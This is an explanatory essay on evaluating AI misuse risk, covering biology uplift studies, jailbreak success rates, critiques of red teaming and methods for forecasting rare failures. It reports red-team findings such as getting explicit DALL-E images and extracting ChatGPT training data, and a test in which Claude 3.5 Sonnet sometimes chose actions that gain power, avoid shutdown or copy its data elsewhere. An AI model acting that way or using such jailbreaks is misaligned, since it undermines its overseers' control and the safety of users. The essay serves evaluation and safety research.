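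The experiment could easily have missed a large effect of AI help, because so few people finished. The main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

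Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer, such as troubleshooting experiments on paper. Novices with AI got more than 17% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. That is about 3.4 times the accuracy, so the headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The study was small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 doing the programming tasks.

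The two studies are compatible because carrying out a laboratory procedure, unlike answering questions about it, takes manual skill and the ability to recognize what has gone wrong. How much a model helps also depends on what other resources the person has. On one task in Zhang and colleagues' study, AI made no clear difference because the participants had received the scientific paper on which the task was based and no longer needed help finding the information.

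Both studies used models from 2025, and today's are much stronger. Developers have also raised their ratings of biological risk. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation than earlier models, partly because of the company's own trials with novices. Anthropic has since given Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the same designation. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better tools and more practised users could increase the effect.

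There is no comparable evidence on the last step, which is whether anyone acts on the answer. Volunteers in a study don't intend to hurt anyone. They also don't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, steps that Hong and colleagues left out of their experiment.

### The worst case and "security theater"

People who work in security usually plan for the worst case, because an attacker needs only one method that works. The average success rate of all known methods is therefore irrelevant. Of the 37 jailbreaks Souly and colleagues tested, the best scored about 0.74 on average, and most did far worse. But picking the most effective jailbreak for each request raised the average to at least 0.95 on all three models, so someone willing to try them all could nearly always get a useful answer.

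The worst-case view is less helpful for deciding what to fix first, because a long enough search finds a working attack on almost any model. The developer also needs to know how hard each attack is to find and how good an answer it produces.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and 104 research papers. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the exercises published specific examples of harmful behaviour. Descriptions of the fixes were often too vague to show whether the problems had gone away. Testers with little time went back to the areas where failures were easiest to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested.

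Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They also criticise the choice of targets. Of the 104 papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition is disputed, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. If a model explains how to make a bomb, its safeguards are weak, but the same information may also be on Wikipedia.

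Red teaming sometimes changes a product before anyone can misuse it. Ahmad and colleagues report that outside testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a way to get sexually explicit pictures by describing things that merely look like sexual content. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before releasing the system. Testers of GPT-4o's voice mode discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice, which nobody had been looking for. These examples show that red teaming can work, but they don't show how often it does, because OpenAI chose to publish them about its own products.

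Feffer and colleagues accept part of this reply. In all six cases, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They object to vague goals and missing follow-up, and they offer questions for organisers, such as who is responsible for fixing what the testers find. Releasing a model after red teaming also doesn't prove that the testing was theatre if the developer fixed the problem first. At DEF CON in 2024, CSET found more clarity about red teaming than a year earlier but still had questions about how much it can improve safety.

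One of Feffer and colleagues' examples shows how slowly a company can respond to a reported failure. Outside researchers found that they could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, and told OpenAI. They published their paper 90 days after telling the company, which made the attack harder only after publication.

### Attackers, ordinary users and agents

Judging a model by its worst-case behavior makes sense when the concern is determined attackers. Automated search suits this case because it does roughly what they would do. If it finds an attack within a realistic budget, the developer should assume that someone else can find it too. It then remains to check whether the model's answer is correct and whether it gives the attacker anything they didn't already have. A search that finds no attack is weaker evidence about risk than one that succeeds.

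For ordinary users, how often a failure occurs matters more. A harmless question that occasionally draws a bad reply may affect thousands of people, while a bizarre prompt that no customer would type is a minor problem even if it works every time. DeepMind's 2022 attacker found some failures on harmless questions, including the offensive answer about becoming invisible, but its questions were not a sample of what real users ask. To estimate the frequency, a developer needs real requests, as in the method of Jones and colleagues. They suggest running it continuously after release, so that the developer can see the highest probabilities of a bad reply rising before the first failure occurs.

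According to Jones and colleagues, searching for failures can turn up behaviour that is too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common behaviour by testing the wrong kind of input. A developer who fixes only what the search finds could spend a lot of effort on failures that users would never have encountered.

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker, for example by deleting the wrong files. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on a simple version of this problem. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions. One action would gain the model more power, keep it from being shut down, or move its data elsewhere. The method forecast how likely the model was to choose that action under the riskiest instructions, with an average error of 5 percentage points,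 compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, the model only chose answers on a test, and it may not behave the same way when it can take the action.

An agent's mistakes also lead to harm more directly. The agent itself acts, so the harm doesn't depend on whether a reader understands the answer, needs it or has bad intentions. Small chances of a mistake can add up over the many actions of a single task. A permission check or a request for the user's confirmation can still prevent the harm, so the developer needs to test the agent both with and without them.
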